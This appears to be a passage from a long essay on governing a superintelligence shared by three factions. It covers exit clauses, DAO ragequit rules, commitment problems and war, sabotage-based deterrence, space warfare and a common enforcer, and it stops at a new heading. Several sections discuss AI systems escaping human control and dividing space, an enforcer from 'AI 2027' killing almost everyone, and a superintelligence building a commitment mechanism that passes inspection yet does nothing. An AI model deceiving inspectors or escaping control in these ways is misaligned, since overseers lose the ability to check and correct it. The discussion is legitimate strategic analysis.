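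The timing of exit also matters. Forethought's article on early agreements compares them to insurance, which a homeowner must buy before lightning strikes. If the parties can leave after they know the outcome, the lucky ones will want to leave too. Suppose A and C agree that whoever has the more successful decade will share its gains with the other. If A's space industry flourishes, A can avoid paying by leaving. The factions could prevent this by allowing exit before they make such a bet, suspending it while the bet is open, and allowing it again once whoever owes has paid.

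Suspending the exit right could let the majority exploit a faction that can't leave, so the agreement would still need an exception for serious breaches. Moorhouse suggests another exception for deals that a party badly misjudged, given what it could have known at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress or mistake. Such a misjudgement is hard to tell from ordinary regret. B would have to show that it had misread the evidence before the factory test, and the test result alone wouldn't be enough.

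A, B and C could also agree on fixed exit dates. Moorhouse discusses agreements that cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, after which the parties negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. Regular dates would let A, B and C learn before committing for longer. But as a date approached, all three would have reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, and whoever was strongest would get the best terms.

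### The terms of an exit clause

An exit clause has to specify when a member may leave. Philosophers disagree about when a region may leave a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accept secession only as a remedy for serious injustice, which may include a government's persistent violation of an agreement on self-rule. Others think that a majority in a region may leave simply because it wants to. Under the stricter view, C could leave if A and B kept withholding the machine time they owed it, but somebody would have to judge whether they had done so. Letting members leave at will would avoid the need for that judgment, but it would also make it easier for them to threaten to leave.

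The encyclopedia also discusses permanent minorities, which lose too often to take comfort in the thought of winning next time. A clause could protect such a minority by letting C leave after, say, ten lost votes in a row. That condition would be easy to check but also easy to abuse, because C could trigger it by making ten proposals that nobody else would accept.

If C is a country, its government might want to leave when many of its citizens would rather stay. Leventoglu and colleagues point out that secession is a collective right, so it does little for individuals who disagree with their own group. Requiring a two-thirds majority in a referendum would help the citizens who want to stay, but it would give them no way to remain with A and B if they lost.

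The length of the notice period is also hard to set. A year would give everyone time to negotiate and perhaps change C's mind. It would also give A and B time to move the best machines elsewhere, and C time to use the joint system to prepare to become their rival. A superintelligence might do so much research in a year that the terms would be out of date. The factions could shorten the notice to a few weeks, freeze hardware transfers and let every faction see the others' orders until C had left.

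"A fifth of the hardware" also needs a definition. If the system has grown a hundredfold since C joined, a fifth of the original machines is only 0.2% of the present total. A share of the current hardware would be fairer if all three had paid for the growth. To keep C from getting the worst machines, the factions could let C sort everything into five lots, then have A and B choose four and leave C the last. C would then want all five to be equally good. This works only if C knows as much about the machines as the others do. If A's engineers have maintained them for years, A may know which ones are about to fail.

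A and B might prefer to buy C out with money. C could accept if the money would let it buy machines or hire the joint system to restore its forests. Otherwise, C would be selling its only means of restoring them.

The most dangerous term is probably the one about the model. If C leaves with machines but without the weights, it has no superintelligence, and its threat to leave will do little to stop A and B from exploiting it. If it takes a copy, there will be one more superintelligence under separate command. Even a tiny member could cause this, because a copy is complete whatever the member's share. It could contribute 1% of the hardware, leave a week later with the full weights and run them on machines from elsewhere. A minimum period of membership would make this less tempting. A and B could also give C an older version of the model, or keep the weights and agree to run the model for C,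 though the second option would leave C almost as dependent on them as before.

A, B and C could still share some functions after C left, such as the power grid or the training of new models. Tushnet's *E Uno Plures* (2025) describes how a negotiated secession turns bargaining over domestic law into bargaining over treaties. This can be easier than it sounds, because existing treaties on many topics can serve as templates. A, B and C would have fewer templates, since nobody has yet written a treaty between the owners of superintelligences that used to be one system.

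The factions would also want limits on how a leaver may use its share. A and B might demand that C build no weapons and admit inspectors. C would want a guarantee that A and B would keep their machines out of the wilderness, since it would no longer have a vote to stop them. The value of 0.09 does not include the loss of that vote. For a faction that cares as much about what others do as about its own projects, leaving could be worse than staying even with constant returns.

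### Exit from online treasuries

Some online groups already let members leave with a share of the common property. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages money under rules written into blockchain software. MolochDAO, which began funding work on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019, introduced a rule called ragequit. The software pays a grant about a week after members approve it. During that week, anyone who didn't vote for the grant can give up their shares and withdraw a proportional part of the treasury.

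Suppose the treasury holds $1 million and C owns 20% of the shares. The other members approve a grant of $100,000 that C considers a waste. If C leaves before the grant is paid, it gets $200,000. If it stays, its share of the remaining money is $180,000. Members who voted for the grant cannot leave until the software has paid it, so they can't commit everyone's money and then withdraw their own. A, B and C could use a similar lock to make their bets binding. The software also cancels a grant if so many members leave that the rest would bear far more of the cost than they had expected.

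Nouns DAO went further and let members split the organisation. It raises money by auctioning one digital artwork a day, and each artwork gives its owner a vote on how to spend the treasury. In 2023 it adopted a rule that let the owners of at least a fifth of the artworks set up a new organisation and take a proportional share of the money. That September, the owners of more than half of the artworks did so and took about $27 million. The old organisation continued its daily auctions with less than half of its former treasury. The new one had its own ragequit rule, and most of its members soon cashed out.

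Members left only partly because they disagreed over spending. The artworks had been selling for less than their share of the treasury, so traders bought them to leave at a profit. A right to leave with a copy of a superintelligence's weights could attract the same kind of buyer if a share cost less than the copy was worth.

In other respects, these groups had an easier task. Money has nearly constant returns, because $27 million buys as much after a split as before. Nobody in the old organisation had to fear what the leavers would do with it. The software also made the payments automatically, whereas C would have to collect machines from buildings that A or B might be guarding.

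### How one exit could lead to another

If C left, A would hold 50 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 62.5%, and could pass any order by itself. B would lose the power to block orders that it had shared with C. Unless A offered B new protection, B might then leave too, taking 30% of the original hardware. The separate systems of A, B and C would be worth 0.35, 0.16 and 0.09, or about 0.61 in total, so the two exits would have destroyed almost two fifths of the original value.

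A might even want C to leave. Under the original rules, A can do nothing without a partner, but if C left, A would command a system worth 0.72 for as long as B stayed. A could try to drive C out by rejecting everything C asked for. B would want C to stay, and might vote for C's wilderness just to prevent C from leaving.

Fear could have the same effect as the change in votes. Once C has its own superintelligence, B has to consider what C may do with it, and can respond only through a system that A controls. If B expects C to leave, it may leave first, before A has the votes to rewrite the exit clause. Each departure would add another commander who can act without asking the others, giving those who remain more reason to want their own system.

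The factions could remove one cause of such a chain by limiting each member to half the votes, much as Intelsat limited its largest member to 40%. After C's exit, A and B would have 50% each, and neither could give orders without the other. B would be safer, but deadlock would be more likely because A could no longer turn to C for a majority when B refused.

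## Whether separate holders could keep the peace

Suppose A, B and C have carried out a partition, and each now commands its own superintelligence. Each gave up its chance of ruling alone in return for a guaranteed share, so the bargain is worth little if a stronger rival can later take that share away. Whether they would fight depends largely on how quickly their relative strength changes and how hard it is to attack a well-defended share.

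### How a fair split drifts apart

A starts with 50% of the hardware, as much as B and C together. Suppose that B and C double their hardware every year and A grows 10% faster, multiplying its own by 2.2. After n years, A's share of all the hardware is

1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1)

Without anyone breaking a rule, A's share reaches 72% after ten years and 92% after twenty-five. A then has about eleven times as much as B and C together.

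Such a gap could arise just because the factions want different things. A builds factories, which can build more factories. C uses its machines to restore forests, which add nothing to its computing power, so it would fall behind by using its share as it intended.

In Forethought's article on early agreements, Moorhouse suggests that the parties could agree to grow in proportion. In the example, A could slow down, or it could stay at half by handing over about 4.5% of its hardware every year. A might resent giving hardware to rivals who, in its view, waste their machines on trees, and it might stop once it was strong enough to refuse.

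### Promises that the stronger side won't keep

Even if A doesn't want to attack anyone, B might attack A while B still has a chance of winning. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight, since war destroys things both sides could have kept by settling beforehand. One answer is that states know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and have reasons to misrepresent both. The other is the commitment problem, which also kept C from joining a federation it had no right to leave.

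A small example shows how the problem can cause a war even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose A and B, leaving C aside, can divide 1 unit of income in each of five periods. If they fight, the winner gets all the income from then on, but the war costs each side 0.1 per period. B would win with a probability of 0.5 now, but only 0.2 from the second period onwards. If B fights now, it can expect

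5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.0

If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole unit in the first period. After that, B could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period from a war, so A has no reason to give it more. The best peace that B can count on is therefore worth

1 + 4 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.4

B attacks, and the two sides end up with 4 units between them instead of 5. Both would have preferred an equal split, worth 2.5 to each, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep to it after the first period.

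The figure of 1.4 assumes that A can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the two sides always split the savings from avoiding war equally, B would get 0.2 in each later period and 1.8 in total, which is still less than 2.0. Peace would hold if B could claim all the savings, but a party that is losing power has little leverage to demand that.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. The speed matters a great deal. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in equal steps instead of all at once:

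| Period | B's chance of winning | What B expects if it fights from then on | What A must give B that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A can make every transfer because none exceeds the 1 unit available. The transfers add up to 2.0, as much as B could expect from an immediate war, and B would never do better by attacking. A keeps 3.0, so both sides can accept the decline. A superintelligence makes a sudden decline more likely, because a software breakthrough could change the balance of power within weeks.

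A longer future makes peace harder to keep. With ten periods instead of five, B would expect 4.0 from fighting now and 1.9 from the best reliable peace. Parties dividing galaxies have a very long future. Higher costs of war make peace more attractive, but in the five-period example war would have to cost each side 0.3 per period, together 60% of all income, before B preferred peace.

According to Powell (2004), several economic models of coups and secessionist civil wars share this mechanism. Each model includes a rapid change in strength, a limit on what one side can transfer immediately, and no way to bind anyone to later transfers. A could reduce the change in strength by giving B some of its hardware beforehand. If this kept B's later chance of winning at 0.35 or more, B would no longer gain by attacking. A might agree, since it would lose more in a war, but both sides would have to foresee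 the shift and agree on its size.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the years before any state has a superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. After a partition, those years are over because every faction has a superintelligence. But the danger would return whenever one faction seemed close to having a much better system.

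### Three conditions for a balance that polices itself

If the shifts are gradual enough, rivals may be able to deter each other from cheating without a higher authority, because each punishes small violations and expects to deal with the others for a long time. Moorhouse gives three conditions for this: each party can observe the others' resources and capabilities, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and all are patient enough to value future cooperation over an immediate gain. American and Soviet arms control treaties relied on a similar idea, using satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance.

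Large data centres are fairly easy to observe because they give off a lot of heat and inspectors can count the chips inside. Software is much harder to observe. If C tripled the work it got from each chip, inspectors counting its chips would notice no change, but its 20% of the hardware would do as much work as 60% did before, which is more than A's half could do.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a real example of observers missing a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its leading American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. Observers could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If a country stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, a rival might think the country was preparing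 to dominate the world and attack it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about inspections. They argue that a project to build a superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, conditions under which inspections have tended to work. A partition removes both conditions, because C would use its superintelligence for everything, including forests. Inspectors could find its machines planning tree planting on Monday, and C could have them designing weapons on Tuesday. C could also store thousands of specialised military versions of the model as files, which take up almost no space until they run.

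Imperfect inspection may still deter cheating if the gains from cheating are small. Suppose each faction gets 1 unit a year under the agreement, while a faction that cheats secretly gets 1.2 a year until it is caught and 0.5 a year from then on. If a faction values next year's units at 90% of this year's, honesty is worth a total of 10 units to it. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of being caught in any one year is below about 4.4%, so inspectors could miss most violations and still deter them.

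The calculation breaks down if secret gains can add up to a decisive advantage. Suppose a faction could attack and either take its rival's share too, for 2 units a year forever, or fail and be left with 0.5. Cooperation still gives it 1. Attacking is the better gamble if its chance of success, q, satisfies

2q + 0.5 × (1 − q) > 1

which means q must be above one third. How much the faction values the future no longer matters, because both the gain and the loss last forever. Patience therefore helps keep the peace only as long as nobody can win outright. Against that background, a faction that cares about the next billion years may be more dangerous than one that cares about the next ten. A faction that valued its resources by the logarithm would need a better than even chance, since halving its income would be exactly as bad for it as doubling it would be good.

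The weapons available determine whether one attack can be decisive. Copies of one model share its flaws, so A might be able to disable both of the others at once. To reduce this risk, the factions could make their systems less alike or keep some machines disconnected from any network. Moorhouse points out that rivals have sometimes limited their own defences for similar reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile shields so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable to retaliation, which made striking first less attractive.

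Advanced AI might also let parties bind themselves. Moorhouse suggests that each side could let an AI system decide whether to retaliate, and the system would follow through even when its owners no longer saw the point. Such a system could answer a small violation with a small punishment, unlike the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to launch a nuclear counterattack. A party could also install a system that would damage that party's own property if the party broke the agreement. In the war example, A could use one to guarantee B half of every period's income, so B would have no reason to attack. But B would have to inspect A's system thoroughly, and a superintelligence might be good at building one that passed every inspection and then did nothing when A broke the agreement.

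### Sabotage as a way to keep the balance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, they sabotage its project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, giving the offender a chance to back down at each step. The proposal also includes inspections, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack on one would kill few civilians.

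MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a project beforehand. It can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Their main example of a project that would justify sabotage is one where AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

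B and C could use the same method to hold back A's growth. If A grows 10% faster than they do each year, they could restore the original balance annually by destroying about 9% of its machines. If they waited ten years, they would have to destroy 61%, which would be hard to distinguish from a war. Frequent small attacks would be safer if everyone accepted them as a routine part of the arrangement, but it is hard to imagine A accepting them.

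In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on, but more slowly. A delay matters little to a state that hopes to rule the world or fears being ruled by a rival.

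This objection is stronger against the original proposal than against its use after a partition. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep anyone from building a superintelligence, so a delay leaves the problem unsolved. B and C only want to keep A from getting too far ahead, and an attack on the scale of Stuxnet would undo about a year of A's extra growth. But A would have its own superintelligence to defend against the attack.

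Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the parties would know when to act. AI Frontiers describes how war could start because each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so concludes that it has to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that a clear series of warnings reduces it. They expect a runaway improvement in AI to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could be too quick for that, in which case A's rivals might learn of its breakthrough only after they had lost.

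Researchers also disagree about whether the parties should protect their machines. MAIM works better if the machines stay exposed, so Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. The parties could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would gain less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

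For A, B and C, resilience seems the better choice as long as all three can achieve it. Copies of the weights are cheap to store in many places, so an attack is unlikely to destroy a faction's model for good. If each faction also spread its machines over many sites, a first strike would leave most of them running, which makes a sudden attack less tempting. But the factions could no longer cut back a neighbour that was growing too fast, so the slower problem of unequal growth would remain.

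How badly the factions need such protection depends on what each would gain by racing ahead. Katzke and Futerman think that a race between states is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and being left behind 0. A side that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p expects 4p from restraint and 2 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above two thirds. Good inspections could make it that confident. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race whatever it believed about the other.

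Factions A, B and C may be closer to the second case. One of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for restraint is that a state might lose control of its own superintelligence. The factions' systems already obey them, so a faction that pulled ahead would be less likely to destroy itself. That reason for restraint would still apply if the factions feared that the next, more powerful generation might not obey.

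### Threats from behind a secure border

Even a faction that nobody can attack might have to give up resources to its neighbours. Faction A could threaten to destroy every forest on its own land unless faction C handed over a tenth of its machines. C's defences could not stop this, because A would not need to cross a border to carry out the threat.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns of this kind of extortion, and even a little of it could do a lot of damage. Suppose C considers a unit of resources spent on destroying nature 50 times as bad as a unit spent on protecting it is good. If everyone else protected nature with 99% of all resources, and A spent the remaining 1% on carrying out a threat, C would value the outcome at 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, about half of what it would have been if all resources had gone to protecting nature. If A spent 2%, the total would be slightly below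 zero.

Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Forethought expects that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could gradually lose their resources to people who are more willing. C could order its superintelligence never to give in to threats and make this known to everyone. A would then have less reason to threaten C, but if A did not believe C, it might carry out a threat to test whether C would give in. Forethought also doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

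Factions sharing a joint system could also threaten each other while bargaining over its policy. But if every order needs a majority, A cannot use the system to carry out a threat unless B or C votes for the order.

### Defence between galaxies

A divided superintelligence seems much more likely to stay at peace if the holders are very far apart, because distance changes the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to take or destroy a holding with those needed to protect it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Rob Wiblin presented the analysis for 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, in 2026. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that can use most of the galaxy's energy and has reached the limits of known physics. Nobody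 can travel faster than light.

An attacker's most powerful weapon would be a laser. If many stars' worth of solar collectors aimed at the same place, they could deliver about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so such a beam could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second. It would arrive without warning, because no signal can travel faster than light.

But the attacker's information about the target would be 5 million years old by the time the beam hit, because light from the target takes 2.5 million years to arrive and the beam takes as long to get back. Stars and planets would still be easy to hit, since their movements are predictable. A space habitat with an engine would be harder to hit because it can change course. If it had changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, it could be 158 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected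 it, about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The attacker could instead launch solid objects at 90% of the speed of light. They would need no explosives at that speed, and they could look for their targets as they approached. But they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender could stop them without destroying them, by using a laser to blind their sensors and push them slightly off course. Since space is almost empty, they would then probably hit nothing.

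An invasion fleet would have the hardest task because it would have to slow down. It would need to carry fuel for braking across 2.5 million light years, and the braking would be visible for thousands of years. The ships would then face the industry of an entire galaxy with only the supplies they had brought or could find.

Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would usually win, or at least survive while using far fewer resources than the attacker. The attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain from the conquered galaxy. But to prepare, the defender would have to take its stars apart for fuel, spread its people and computers over billions of moving habitats, and accept slow communication between them. An attacker who hated the defender might still fight even if it would lose more than it gained, and a young civilisation that stayed near its stars would be an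 easy target.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant*, finds errors in several steps but thinks the conclusion is probably right. Its main objection is that a laser beam spreads out. The radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L the distance and D the width of the transmitter. With infrared light of one micrometre, a transmitter 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot with a radius of about 29 million kilometres at Andromeda's distance. Narrowing the spot to 300 kilometres would take a transmitter about two thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is far larger than the thousands of kilometres that Millidge mentions, though about a thousand times smaller than the critique's own estimate.

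Even spread over the larger spot, a beam of 10³⁵ watts would destroy the Earth in about six hours, so the objection makes less difference than it seems to. The beam would also be wide enough to hit planets without precise aiming, though a moving habitat could easily be far outside it.

The critic also objects that pushing a projectile off course takes more than a nudge, and estimates that deflecting a million-tonne object detected one light hour from a target 100 kilometres wide would take about 10²⁰ joules. At 90% of the speed of light, the object carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even by the critic's figures the defender uses about a millionth of the energy that the attacker put into the shot. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, a 2026 blog post by sgeos, also identifies delivery over such distances as the point where most weapons fail.

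The analysis covers only the physical side of a war, not spying, hacking or propaganda. Millidge does suggest that cyber defence will win in the long run, because modern cryptography strongly favours the defender. The analysis also assumes two roughly equal sides. If A had taken 92% of everything before the factions left for different galaxies, it could attack even if doing so wasted a great deal of its resources.

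### Rivals who start on the same planet

A, B and C start in the same galaxy. The table shows how quickly the defender's advantages shrink as distance decreases. It ignores gravity and assumes that the attacker knows the target's exact course until the target changes its speed by one metre per second.

| Distance between rivals | Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | How far the target may have moved off course | Most warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
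|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 5 million years | 158 billion km | 280,000 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 6.3 billion km | 11,000 years |
| Sun to the nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 km | Nearly 6 months |
| Earth to Mars, on average | 25 minutes | 1.5 km | 83 seconds |

Millidge recognises this and thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, with only a small advantage for the defender. On a single planet, even that small advantage is doubtful. Data centres and power stations cannot be moved out of the way, a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and a cyberattack takes a fraction of a second. Even a successful defence could ruin what a faction cares about, since the fighting would burn C's forests whichever side won.

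Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about war in space. Attacks, including asteroids steered at a planet, could come from any direction. The victim might be unable to strike back and might never learn who was responsible. The two works disagree partly because this description fits rivals who live on planets better than it fits the scattered habitats in Millidge's essay.

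The original wishes of A, B and C make the early period especially difficult. A's first factories and solar collectors in space would be fragile, and the others could easily destroy them with debris or small missiles. If A had a few decades to expand, it could collect far more energy than anyone on Earth and threaten the planet with lasers or asteroids. B and C would therefore be like the declining side in the war example, with a good chance of winning now but a poor one later. They might attack the first factories even though A only meant to make steel.

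The factions could slow this shift by expanding together. If B and C each owned part of the early industry in space, A's growth would strengthen them too. The factions could also limit how much energy anyone collects near the Earth until all three have spread out, though A would have to postpone the project it cares about most.

Factions would also race to settle distant places. Millidge and Wiblin both argue that if nobody can take a settled galaxy by force, its first owner will probably keep it, so each faction has a strong reason to arrive first. Speed would matter more than a long head start. A probe travelling to Andromeda at 91% of the speed of light would arrive about 30,000 years before one travelling at 90%. At 99%, it would arrive about 250,000 years before the 90% probe but need almost five times as much energy per kilogram. Rivals could use a large part of their resources on speed,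 although all of them would be better off if they agreed to travel more slowly.

An agreement about who gets which galaxy would remove the reason to race, if everyone kept it. But whoever settles a galaxy first has the advantage of defending it. If C had been promised Andromeda and A's probes settled it first, C would see this only 2.5 million years later. C would then have to attack a prepared defender, which would be as ruinous as the attacks that were supposed to be too ruinous for anyone to launch on C's own galaxy. The factions would need to check each other's probes before launch, or send a common enforcer with them, while all three were still close enough to stop a ship heading for the wrong place.

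## A common enforcer over the divided parts

A, B and C could each command their own superintelligence and jointly own a fourth system, the enforcer, that holds them all to the agreed terms. B would then have less reason to attack A out of fear of what A might do later. But an enforcer that can restrain three superintelligences would probably have to be one itself, so the factions would still share a superintelligence.

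### Consensus-1

The most detailed picture of such an arrangement comes from a fictional AI Futures Project scenario from early 2026, in which three AI systems avoid a war by dividing outer space. Deep-2, a Chinese system, gets 50%, and Agent-4, which an American company built, gets 25%. Both have escaped human control. Elara-3, which still serves the United States and its allies, gets the other 25% and keeps the Earth, which the other two care little about.

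Deep-2 and Agent-4 together get three quarters of space, even though they would probably lose an all-out war and, shortly before the deal, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They can demand so much because Elara-3 wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small guaranteed share to the risk of losing everything. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are more willing to gamble because they could win so much.

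As a rough check on these numbers, Moorhouse's logarithmic model implies that a side with a 90% chance of winning should accept no less than about 40% of the total. Elara-3 would settle for 25% only if it expected the war to destroy at least 40% of the value of winning. A could use the same advantage against C. If A cared only about how much industry it could build and C dreaded any damage to its forests, A might get far more than half, and the enforcer would then protect that unequal bargain.

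The three systems design Consensus-1 to enforce their deal. Publicly, it will enforce an arms control treaty on AI, and only top American officials know that it will also divide space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year.

Until then, the parties rely on crude measures that inspectors can easily check. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use them to train new models. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden chips below 5% of the total. Only 13% of AI computing power had been serving customers, which limits the disruption, but companies still have to ration access, and some people fear economic collapse. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a limit on the pace of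 AI progress replaces the ban.

Parts of this resemble real proposals. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, from a draft treaty against building superintelligence, would gather AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them or confirm that they were off. According to the notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Governments could therefore watch production of special chips fairly easily today, but after a partition, a superintelligence might design factories that no inspector knew about.

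A, B and C have an advantage over the parties in the scenario because they still share one system. They could avoid most of the shutdown by making the chips and testing the enforcer before they separate, while the joint system carries on with its ordinary work.

In the scenario, Consensus-1 remains an impartial judge for decades, but a story is not evidence that a real enforcer would. Its author finds it just as plausible that the deal collapses into a world war, and chose the happier branch largely because it was easier to model. In *AI 2027*, the earlier scenario that introduced Consensus-1, the American and Chinese systems jointly design it, supposedly to help both countries flourish. It actually serves those systems, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The superintelligence that A, B and C share is obedient, so they have less to fear from its motives. But if they made a serious mistake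 in designing the enforcer, they might have nothing strong enough to stop it.

They would also have to trust each other's contributions to the design. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that a weaker AI system could tell whether a much stronger one was cheating while they built a successor together. The weaker system would want compensation for that risk, perhaps more than the stronger one would give. A, B and C would begin with copies of the same model, so C's copies should understand the design as well as A's. But C would have fewer copies to search for hidden flaws. If the factions waited until A's system had improved, C might no longer be able to check A's work.

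### How strong the enforcer has to be

Suppose that strength in a conflict is proportional to hardware. The enforcer holds a fraction e of all the hardware, and A, B and C divide the rest 50:30:20. To match A by itself, the enforcer needs

e = 0.5 × (1 − e)

which gives e = 1/3. It needs less if the factions under attack fight on its side.

| Who attacks | Share the enforcer needs if it acts alone | Share it needs if the other factions help |
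|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Any amount |
| B and C | 33% | Any amount |
| A and C | 41% | 29% |
| A and B | 44% | 38% |
| All three | 50% | No one is left to help |

To protect C from A and B, the enforcer needs about 38% of all the hardware, even with C's help. That would leave A, B and C with about 31%, 19% and 12.5%. A smaller share could be enough if defence were easier than attack, as it may be between galaxies. On a single planet, the enforcer might need more.

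The factions would probably not want to leave so many machines idle until an attack came. But if these chips can run only the enforcer, the enforcer would have to do any other work that A, B and C wanted done on them. The factions would then again be sharing more than a third of their capacity in one common system, and would need quotas for it.

The enforcer's share would also shrink if the factions grew faster than it did. Suppose it starts with half of the hardware and grows by 50% a year while the factions grow by 60%. After ten years it has about 34%, which is barely enough to match A alone. To keep its share, it would need a regular part of all new hardware, in effect a tax. It would also need software as good as that of the systems it restrains, so somebody would have to train its successors.

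### Binding each system instead

In Forethought's article on early agreements, Moorhouse imagines an enforcer as an impartial military that the United States and China build together. AI systems would control it, with orders to enforce the deal and otherwise keep the peace. Moorhouse also discusses two ways to avoid such a force. The parties could make their own systems enforce the terms, or they could merge so many functions that fighting would do them too much harm.

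*Treaty-Following AI* works out the legal side of the first alternative. An AI agent would obey its state's orders except where an order would violate a particular treaty. A could tell its superintelligence to build mines almost anywhere, but the system would refuse to build them in C's wilderness. This could also protect secrets, because inspectors could concentrate on whether the system would refuse a forbidden order. Otherwise, they might have to see A's orders to its system.

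A could defeat the arrangement by running a copy without the restriction. The factions would still have to watch every large collection of chips, and they would need a way to stop any unrestricted copy they found. They would also need to agree on what the treaty meant. *Treaty-Following AI* considers two solutions. The systems could apply international law's existing general rules for reading treaties, or the states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. That body would serve as a common judge for A, B and C, even though they would have no common army.

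The factions could bind themselves by merging production, with A making everyone's robots, B everyone's chips and C everyone's electricity. A faction that started a war would then lose supplies it needed to fight. The early members of the European Union gave up some of their separate functions partly for this reason. The protection might not last with superintelligences. If A's system could learn to make chips within a few months, A could prepare for war by building its own chip factory.

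Moorhouse thinks the parties could combine several of these methods, and on balance he is hopeful that a deal could hold. But he suspects that the most promising methods may seem too strange and untested for political leaders to rely on.

### How a minimal government grows

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a much gentler enforcer. A wizard reveals a group of unsettled islands, and people with similar values found communities there. One bans all sexual deviancy, another has no business regulation, and a third forbids open boxes of donuts at work. A central authority called UniGov lets the communities live as they like but protects everyone's right to leave. Anyone unhappy can get a free ticket to another island at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to stop them.

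Alexander mentions the resemblance to Nozick's framework of communities and describes what protecting the right to leave and keeping the peace would require. UniGov needs an army, and every community has to help pay for it. UniGov also limits carbon emissions, because one island's pollution can ruin another, and keeps out broadcasts and goods that a community doesn't want.

Children are the hardest case. A child may not know that leaving is possible, so UniGov regulates how parents raise children and teaches every child about the other islands. Some parents might raise their children where high taxes pay for good schools, then move away to avoid the taxes, so UniGov taxes them after they leave.

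UniGov gains each new power as a reasonable answer to a real problem, and by the end it has an army, an environmental policy, a school curriculum and a tax system, though Alexander still regards it as a government that does very little. The enforcer could grow in the same way. A's orbital solar collectors might shade C's forests, or B's superintelligence might be so persuasive that C wanted its broadcasts blocked. If the factions were countries, some children born in C would rather live under B. A charter that dealt only with armed attack would give the enforcer no instructions for these cases.

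### Who commands the enforcer

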